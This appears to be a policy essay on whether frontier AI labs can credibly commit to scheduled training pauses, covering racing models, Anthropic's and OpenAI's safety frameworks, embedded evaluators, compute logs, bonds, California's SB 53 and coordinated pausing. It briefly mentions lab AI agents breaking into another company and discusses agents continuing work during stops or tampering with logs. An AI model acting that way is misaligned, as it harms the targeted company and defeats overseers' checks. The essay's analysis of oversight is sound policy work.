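A lab that is 90 days ahead can stop alone for a while without losing its lead. Each stop shortens that lead by 14 days if its rival never stops, so the lab would still be six days ahead after six cycles, or a little over two years, and would lose the lead during the seventh stop. A 30-day lead would last through two stops, or about nine months. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be shorter than 30 days.

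If the lab made up five of the 14 days each time, a 90-day lead would last ten cycles. Either way, a planned stop hurts a lab's competitive position much more in a close race, when managers are most likely to cut corners on safety, than when the lab is clearly ahead.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s, using that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after any disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, a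 team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is. If a team slightly reduces its safety level, s, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the team also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases (with n teams) in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and if that exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team picks a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

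The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity both increase the risk. However, if teams know only their own capability and μ is large, extra teams can reduce it, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. More surprisingly, information also increases the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that a team without this knowledge doesn't have.

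This is consistent with the repeated game, in which seeing more helps, because the two models concern different facts. It helps if each lab can see whether the other has stopped, but it may hurt if each can see exactly how close the race is. Labs would find it hard to show that they have stopped without also showing how close the race is, since they publish test scores with every new model.

*Racing to the Precipice* models a single race with one winner. Each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't respond to what rivals did earlier. The model therefore fits the final stretch of a race better than a long series of stops.

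*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a more recent model, has firms divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bueno de Mesquita, who helped create the model, and his colleagues began by asking how many firms there should be, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, because a firm that drops out still faces the danger from the others.

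### What became of earlier promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No leading lab announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model, and Musk launched his own AI company in July.

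A single six-month pause has no later rounds in which to punish a cheat, so labs playing this game would ignore the request. The labs may also have disagreed that GPT-4's successors would be dangerous, in which case competition may have had little to do with their response.

Anthropic's promise is a better test because the company made it voluntarily. The first version of its safety framework, in September 2023, committed it to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training, and to stop if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

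Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which a careful developer pauses, others move forward, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic gave up the promise because of competitive pressure it expected.

Under the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it can match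 them.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to skip a stop is greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". It is also unclear whether the promises apply yet. One test for a highly capable model is whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, with more acceleration likely to follow. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was a factor of 1.9.

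People still disagree about how binding Anthropic's old promise was. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy. A LessWrong commenter replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in that way more than a dozen times. Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though they prefer a company to be honest about its constraints.

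Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included a clause under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. But OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but was still applying the existing version to Astra on September 1.

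Labs may include clauses like these in good faith. In the repeated game, each lab keeps stopping because the other would retaliate if it didn't. If one lab promised to stop whatever happened, its rival would lose nothing by continuing. But retaliation here means weakening safeguards, which endangers everyone. A lab could also retaliate because it wrongly believed that its rival had cheated. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts first is a sensible protection against that.

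The labs came close to such a misunderstanding in August 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic said on a Friday, in connection with a 186-page report on its safeguards, that it did not need to pause, and OpenAI announced its RL pause the following Tuesday. Without those dates, Anthropic's statement can look like a rival taking advantage of OpenAI's pause. Anthropic's own RL pause, then undisclosed, may well have overlapped with OpenAI's before either company had announced one. If so, both labs briefly reached the best joint outcome in the game, though the public, at least, could not have known it.

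### How a stop shrinks

A lab under competitive pressure is more likely to narrow what its reflection periods cover than to announce that it has abandoned them, because narrowing them is easier.

Exemptions are usually the first thing to weaken a planned stop, and there are usually good reasons for them. Anthropic's 14-day wait does not apply to safety research, for which staff may use a new model once they have confirmed that it is safe, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). This exemption is sensible because a safety measure should not delay safety work. But it also gives every team a reason to describe its project as safety research, so the exempt share of the work can grow with each stop even if nobody lies.

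Competition can also shorten a stop before it starts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. Amodei has said the wait may grow.

A lab can also lengthen the interval between stops. Anthropic's first safety framework called for a comprehensive assessment of its models at least every three months as it improved them after pretraining. In October 2024 the company changed this to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. This may have been the right decision, and a lab that found its reflection periods rushed could likewise decide to hold them less often.

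Several small changes to a planned stop can together remove more than half of its effect. Suppose a lab on the specimen schedule shortens each stop from 14 days to 10, lengthens the working stretch from 120 days to 180, and exempts a fifth of its capability work from the stops. It never misses a stop, but the share of capability work it gives up falls from 10.4% to about 4.2%. A rival watching for missed dates would see nothing wrong. The rival might also make the same changes, without either lab having decided to cheat.

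### What staff stand to lose

Rival labs would hire many of the people whose work a stop interrupts. A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated may resent putting an experiment aside every four months, and can leave for a lab that doesn't require it. The first lab then loses a researcher and its rival speeds up. Staff have more power when they act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the company's employees threatened to go to Microsoft, and he was back within days.

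Frontier labs pay people partly in shares, which makes this worse. An engineer with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 if a stop lowered the share price by 5%. A two-week stop should lower it by much less, but an open-ended extension after a bad review might lower it that much. The people who write the review usually hold shares too, and *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes paying them in cash to remove this conflict of interest. The main objection is that an alarm is more credible when the person raising it loses money by doing so. That is true of people who would raise it despite the loss, but a lab can't easily tell in advance who they are.

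For the rest of the staff, a lab could pay more in cash and tell people well before the first stop what they will work on during it. Researchers who already want to answer a question about their own systems are less likely to treat the fortnight as a punishment.

Competition for staff can also encourage a lab to pause. Several people responsible for safety and ethics have left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. A lab chooses whether to disappoint the staff who want a slower pace or those who don't, and the petition suggests that the first group is no longer a small minority.

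### Two leaders that paused anyway

In the single-round game, nobody stops. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested something similar in February 2026, according to Semafor: that no one company could slow development without regulation. By the end of November, with no law or agreement in force, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training. Nolan notes that the summer's pauses came while both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, a time when a company would not want to look slow.

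This is strong evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, but weaker evidence that scheduled pauses are possible. A lab whose agents have broken into another company risks lawsuits, new regulation and resignations if it carries on as before, so stopping may be its best choice whatever its rivals do. A lab facing a scheduled pause on day 121 of an uneventful cycle is under none of those pressures. The pauses that did happen also left most capability work running, so the labs gave up less progress by stopping.

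Anthropic's November delay is a closer test, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. But in Lifland's model the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so Anthropic may have shown mainly that a lab will make a small sacrifice voluntarily.

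*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. It also mentions weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have raised the price on their own. The stock was also less than a month old and volatile. The Straits Times gives a price of $98.85 that morning, up about 8%, which implies a previous close of around $91.50. The shares had dipped below $83 the week before, so they had already risen by about a tenth without any news of a delay. One morning's trading can't show that investors like pauses, but it suggests that a modest pause need not frighten them.

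Other reactions were less friendly. InfoQ quotes a user who had been enjoying Google's latest model and hoped that Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI. Others predicted that the companies would hold back releases but continue their internal research. David Sacks, the former White House head of AI policy, accused Anthropic of circulating draft legislation that would burden much smaller firms by covering any model trained with about 1% of the computing used for today's frontier models. Competitors are unlikely to stop their own work if they believe that a lab's call to slow down is a way to hold them back.

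### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces then push others to adopt it. His main example is hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have told them. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

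The mechanism is plausible, and it could turn the first game into the second, since a lab that skips its stops would lose recruits. But the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it goes against the company's own interests.

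Rivals would find a scheduled stop harder to copy than most practices. They can copy a published incident report or a new monitoring tool at modest cost, and may even save money. To copy a reflection period, a lab has to give up a tenth of its working year, and the first to adopt one becomes easier to overtake while it waits for the others to follow. Assuming it starts with a 90-day lead, which may be generous, it has about two years to persuade them before that lead is gone.

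## How one lab could make its commitment credible

The economist Thomas Schelling described a clinic in Denver that let cocaine addicts arrange their own blackmail. A doctor, for example, could write a letter addressed to the state medical board, confessing to cocaine use and asking the board to revoke the doctor's licence. The clinic kept the letter and tested the doctor at random times. If a test found cocaine, the clinic posted the letter to the board.

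Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up an option if others will treat them differently once it is gone. One of his examples is a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise silence, but both know that the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail. A lab that announces a schedule is in the victim's position. Its managers may intend to stop on day 121, but rivals, regulators and staff know that the managers will have reasons to carry on when the day comes.

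The clinic's arrangement suggests three tests for a lab's promise:

- Can outsiders see a breach? Random testing made a relapse hard to hide.
- Does a breach cost the lab more than it gains? The doctor's licence was worth more than the drug.
- How easily can the lab rewrite the promise? The clinic held the letter, so the doctor couldn't tear it up on a bad evening.

To be credible, a lab's promise to stop needs a way to detect breaches, a penalty for them, and terms that managers can't easily rewrite. A large fine won't deter a lab if its breaches stay secret, and neither detection nor a fine matters if managers can change the promise the week before a scheduled stop.

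Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has little credibility so far. Outside evaluators now work inside the company and might notice a breach. But in the wording Häggström quotes, Anthropic adopts the wait "as an experiment" and sets no penalty for breaking it. Anthropic also decides which models the wait covers. These terms are reasonable for a trial, but a rival or regulator can't rely on them.

A lab has at least seven tools for strengthening a promise, and each one leaves a gap:

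| Tool | Can outsiders see a breach? | What does a breach cost? | How easily can the lab rewrite or remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published calendar and reports | Only if the lab reports it | Embarrassment | Easily |
| Computing logs | Large runs, if an outsider can read the logs | Nothing directly | Old entries are hard to change, but logging can stop |
| Embedded evaluators | Most breaches, given enough time | Public criticism | The lab can withdraw access |
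| Whistleblower protection | Breaches that staff recognise and report | Depends on who acts on the report | Company policy easily, a law hardly at all |
| Board or trust approval of exceptions | Only if the board publishes its decisions | Possible discipline for managers | Depends on who controls the board |
| Executive pay or a bond | No | A sum set in advance | Hard, if an outsider holds the money |
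| Notice before any change | Shows changes to the promise, not breaches | Nothing directly | Only after the notice period |

### Calendars, reports and logs

If the lab publishes the dates of its pauses, anyone can ask on those dates whether it has stopped. After each pause, the lab could report what work it allowed to continue, which exceptions it made and what faults it found. It should publish the report within weeks, because the longer a breach goes unnoticed, the more the lab gains from it.

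The weakness is that the lab writes the report. Ball points to Amodei's concession that, although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The report can also contain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". If the lab answered the same list of questions after every stop, readers could at least tell when it had left one out.

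Computing logs are harder to embellish. The software that assigns chips to jobs can record who or what started each job, how many chips it used, when it ran and whether anyone kept the resulting model. The entries must account for every chip as running a logged job, serving customers or idle. An outsider can then compare the total with electricity bills and records of the chips the lab has bought or rented.

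To guard against later editing, the lab could publish a cryptographic hash of the log each day. The hash is a short string calculated from the whole file, and changing even one entry would almost certainly change it. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the log since that day, but not that the entries were true to begin with. The lab also has to keep its agents from writing to the log.

Small gaps in a log can hide a lot of work. If a lab has a million chips and its log omits 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could supply 3.4 million chip-hours over a 14-day stop. Meta reported using 1.3 million chip-hours to train the smaller of the two Llama 3 models it released in April 2024. That model is far behind today's frontier, but researchers test many ideas on models of about that size.

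A lab will not want to publish such a log, because its rivals would read it too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. Somebody therefore has to read the log in private and tell the public whether the lab kept its promise.

### What METR may see and say

Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to check whether a lab has stopped work. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and their role includes checking that a company keeps its safety commitments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model.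 Model tests can't show whether a lab has stopped work, because that is entirely a matter of the lab's procedures.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

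METR's publication terms are unusually generous. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

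Until then, Anthropic had much more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

METR seems willing to disagree with its host. In May it wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support one of the February report's conclusions, although it accepted the conclusion on other grounds. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

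Redactions can still leave the public with little to check. In METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic, for example, the company removed evidence that it said might help other developers. This should be less of a problem when a lab stops its capability runs, because an evaluator could report that all runs ended on March 1, apart from two listed exceptions, without revealing anything a rival could use.

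Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and it is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

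The complaint about staffing is partly right. According to Bot Mutiny, the acceleration assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Six evaluators working through a 14-day stop would have 12 person-weeks. However, they would have an easier question to answer, especially if they used the same checks each time. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has similarly said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access in evaluation generally.

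Independence is harder to fix, because few people know enough about frontier AI to do the job and many of them know each other. Money is less of a concern. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lab could also split the work by having an accounting firm with formal independence rules count the chips and METR judge what the experiments were for.

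Gyges is also right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, but METR would presumably tell people that METR had left. A fixed-term contract that required public notice before either side ended it would make withdrawal slower and more embarrassing. OpenAI had announced no plan for embedded evaluators when the Chinese report appeared in October, so for now this tool is available mainly at one lab.

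### Staff, trustees and money

Evaluators can't watch everyone, but a lab's own staff know what their colleagues are working on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared Anthropic's announcement of a pretraining delay on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked whether the delay was real, and another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that someone would blow the whistle if it were false.

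A whistleblower risks a great deal. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after the report. A lab that wants people to believe it will keep to its schedule should state in every employment contract that staff may report a breach to the evaluators, and that doing so can't affect their shares.

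Some exceptions will be legitimate, and the people who approve them should not profit from them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be able to fill this role. Its trustees hold no shares, and the company designed it to choose a majority of the board. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and shareholders might do so if the trustees often refused exceptions. The trustees would also need to publish each decision, because outsiders can't tell a private approval from a lack of oversight.

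A bond that a lab forfeits for working through a stop will deter it only if the bond is larger than the lab's expected gain divided by the chance of detection. If the lab expects to gain $200 million and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the bond must exceed $400 million. If good evaluators raised that chance to 90%, the necessary bond would fall to about $220 million. An independent agent should hold the money so that the lab can't waive its own penalty, and should pay it to a cause named in advance if an arbitrator finds a breach.

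Executive pay works the same way and often has the same flaw. Someone with $1 billion in shares gains $50 million if skipping a stop raises the price by 5%, so losing a $10 million bonus would not change the decision. Losing a tenth of the shares might. But executives who lose money for every recorded breach will prefer that breaches go unrecorded, so the penalty should be much smaller for breaches that the lab reports itself.

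### When a promise becomes law

Companies have a legal right to sue and, as Schelling observed, a "right" to be sued. They don't want to be sued, but if they couldn't be, they could not borrow money or sign contracts, because no one could hold them to their word. A law can likewise give others a way to hold a lab to its safety promises.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, could partly make a lab's commitment credible. It requires companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model above a set computing threshold to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A lab that put its reflection periods into its framework and then skipped one would break California law, even though the law does not require labs to promise such pauses.

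The penalty is small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing and uses half of it for capability research, one 14-day stop affects about $190 million of computing. The maximum fine for skipping it would be about 0.5% of that. A court might count each forbidden training run separately, but even 50 violations would bring at most $50 million in fines.

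SB 53 is more useful for making violations visible. It forbids materially false statements about whether a developer follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An older California law gives similar protection to other employees who report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reported a lab for breaking an ordinary public promise might have neither protection, because breaking such a promise is often legal. Putting the schedule in the framework extends these protections to employees who report that the lab broke it.

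The law does less to stop a developer from rewriting its framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A lab could therefore remove a stop the day before it was due and publish its justification a month later. A promise in a blog post or an essay, which is where Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, isn't automatically part of the framework.

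Consumer protection law covers some of those other promises. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies. A first case usually ends in an order for the company to change its practices, and the company faces large penalties if it breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC alleged that it had violated an order from 2012.

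A lab that advertised its reflection periods to customers while secretly working through them could be punished under consumer law. State law may also cover public statements outside advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so state false advertising law could apply to them. But a lab that openly cancels its next reflection period has probably deceived nobody, so consumer law is much less likely to punish it than a lab that lies about keeping its commitment.

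### Why lawyers prefer vague promises

A lab's lawyers have good reason to keep dates and numbers out of its policies. "We will stop on March 1" is much easier to prove false than "we take the pace of development seriously." Shareholder lawsuits add to the risk, because American courts often dismiss claims over vague corporate optimism but take specific false statements more seriously. A company's own rules can also be used as evidence against it in a negligence suit.

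A dispute of this kind arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for a model that combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. Whoever was right, the dispute gives lawyers little reason to recommend more precise frameworks.

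One answer is to reward precision, for example by protecting a lab from some lawsuits if it makes a specific promise and keeps it. Amodei rejects this kind of protection in general, arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and Mowshowitz quotes the passage and agrees. A narrower reward would be to waive the fine for a first breach that a lab reports within a week, while leaving injured people free to sue.

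Lawmakers could also prevent vague commitments by requiring every framework to state whether the lab schedules stops and, if so, their dates, length and scope. A lab could still answer "none", but that answer would be clear, and customers and recruits could compare it with what other labs had written. The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on voluntary promises alone, but it also supports a law that sets their minimum content.

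### A specimen commitment

A lab that adopted the 14-day schedule might publish something like this:

> (1) The company will stop all capability work for 14 days at a time. In 2027 the stops will run from March 1 to 14, July 13 to 26, and November 24 to December 7. (2) Safety research may continue during a stop. (3) The chief executive may suspend a stop in an emergency. (4) The company will publish a report within 30 days of each stop. (5) The company may update this policy.

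The commitment sounds firm, and its dates are a strength. But managers who wanted to keep working could do so without clearly breaking any of its terms.

They could start by relabelling capability work as safety research. The lab can close most of this gap by restricting what the work leaves behind:

> 2. During a stop, nobody may train or alter a model that the company will deploy or train further, except for urgent safety and security repairs. Staff may train disposable copies only for safety studies that the company listed for the evaluators before the stop. No study may use more than 0.1% of the company's chips, and staff must delete the copies by the last day of the stop.

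Evaluators would then check a random sample of jobs against the list. If 1% of all jobs broke the rule, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, though the evaluators would still have to recognise that it broke the rule.

The first clause does not mention AI agents. A manager could argue that the company's staff had stopped and that the agents were only finishing tasks they had received earlier. Staff could also move experiments to a contractor, or rent chips elsewhere. The definition has to cover all of these:

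> Capability work includes work by staff, contractors, AI agents and automated scripts, on any computer, whoever owns it. Before each stop the company will clear its job queues and withdraw agents' access to training clusters.

An emergency exemption is necessary, but in a close race a rival's new model can feel like an emergency. The chief executive is also the person under most pressure to see it that way. A better clause would list the reasons and make the lab repay the time:

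> 3. The company may suspend a stop only to contain a security breach, prevent physical harm or obey a legal order, and may resume only the work this requires. A competitor's progress does not justify a suspension. Two trustees who hold no shares must approve each suspension within 24 hours. The company will publish the reason within seven days and add the lost days to the end of the stop.

A lab that would fall too far behind by pausing alone needs an agreement with its rivals. That would solve the problem better than loosening the emergency clause.

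The last gap is a quiet edit. Under the original fifth clause, the lab could delete the July stop on July 12. It could also leave the policy alone and circulate a memo that redefines "disposable". Both should require notice:

> 5. Any change that delays, shortens or narrows a stop, including a change to internal guidance, takes effect 150 days after the company publishes the old and new wording side by side. The same notice applies to changes to this clause.

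Stops begin 134 days apart and last 14 days, so any period of 148 days contains at least one complete stop. If a lab had to give 148 days' notice before dropping the commitment, it would have to hold one more stop first, and its critics would have nearly five months to object. If the lab also put the commitment in its SB 53 framework, skipping that last stop would be illegal.

### What no wording can fix

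Better wording of the commitment can't stop researchers from privately thinking about their next experiment. It also can't settle every argument about what an experiment is for, so evaluators will sometimes have to judge whether the lab kept its word. And a lab that no longer believes in the schedule can abandon it after giving 150 days' notice.

A lab's commitment is hardest to make credible near the end of a race. Another reader of the LessWrong post doubted that Amodei would announce a mostly fake pause now, because Anthropic would lose people's trust for a very minor gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. Fines, bonds and shares have the same weakness, because managers who believe they are weeks away from the most valuable technology in history will not worry much about $400 million.

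A lab could make its commitment harder to reverse by having the permissions for starting large training jobs expire on the first morning of each reflection period, and giving an outside evaluator one of the two digital keys needed to renew them. The lab's engineers control the machines and could eventually get around this lock, but several people would have to do so deliberately, and the evaluator would probably notice. The evaluator would also be a target for hackers, and their illness or mistake could delay a legitimate restart. A lab could test the arrangement on one training cluster before relying on it for all of them.

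## How rival labs could stop together

Anthropic's pretraining delay gave its rivals at least six weeks to gain on it. Amodei said this matters because the leading American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If OpenAI and Google had postponed their runs for the same six weeks, none of the three would have lost ground to the others.

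A joint stop removes only the risk of falling behind the other labs that stop. Each lab would still pay for idle chips, and customers would still wait longer for better models. But the fear of falling behind is the main reason labs give for not stopping.

If each lab took its 14 days whenever it liked, the first to stop would be behind until the others had taken their turn, and would have to trust them to take it. With shared dates, each lab would give up the same amount of time, but all would stop at once, so none would have to go first.

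Shared dates also have drawbacks. The start of a model's main RL run is a better time for a safety review than an arbitrary date, but no two labs reach it on the same day. A date might fall between training runs at one lab and in the middle of the most important run at another, so the labs would argue over which date to choose. Fixing dates three years ahead would help, because nobody could know yet which labs they would disadvantage. Shared dates would also require more outside evaluators. A team of six could check four labs in turn, but checking all four at once would take 24 people.

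### Coordinated pausing on a calendar

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a scheme for stopping together in five steps:

1. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
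5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are discovered. The statement doesn't mention pausing because a rival's model failed or because a scheduled date has arrived.

If pauses were scheduled, a date would replace the first three steps of the original scheme. No model would have to fail, and nobody would have to notify anyone. This would remove an awkward part of that scheme, in which a developer that reports a failure halts its competitors, who may doubt the report, and also tells them that the dangerous capability is within reach.

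The fourth step becomes the safety review, which every lab carries out even if nothing has gone wrong. The scope widens from work related to one capability to all capability work.

The fifth step changes most in a calendar scheme, because each lab would resume when it met its own exit condition. If every lab had to wait for a safety threshold, one lab's problem could keep the whole industry stopped. A lab that found a serious fault could stay stopped, and the others could use the original five steps to decide whether to join it. The two schemes complement each other, because labs that already stop together three times a year would have the contacts and procedures for an unplanned stop.

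### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge binds a lab only once enough others have made the same pledge. Suppose four labs each promise to stop on March 1 if all four have signed by February 1. A lab can sign without much risk, because if any of the others refuses, it carries on as before.

It is hard to choose how many labs must sign before the pledge takes effect. If three of the four are enough, each lab would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign and keeps working while the others stop. If all four must sign, any one of them can block the scheme. The pledge also doesn't prevent cheating once it takes effect. If each lab prefers to do whatever its rival does, a pledge may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab prefers to keep working whatever its rival does, the labs also need a way to catch and punish one that secretly carries on.

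An online proposal from 2026 would apply the idea to individual researchers. It would begin with a survey asking lab staff under what conditions they would act. A website would then let them promise to leave capability work for a set number of months if enough of their peers did the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The site would show how many people had signed at each lab without naming the labs. The list of labs included Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the leading American ones.

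The proposal describes its own difficulties. The site would have to confirm where people worked without exposing them to their employers. Researchers could lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who would.

The July statement on pacing gives a rough idea of how many people might sign. By Andrew Trask's count, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three together. Many were senior, so their absence would matter out of proportion to their number. But they only asked the government to prepare tools, which is far easier than walking out.

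Researchers could stop work for a fixed fortnight much more easily than for several months. Many could take the time as annual leave, without defying a manager or endangering a visa. They would also have to persuade colleagues to suspend their AI agents, or the agents would continue much of the work.

### Three calls in four months

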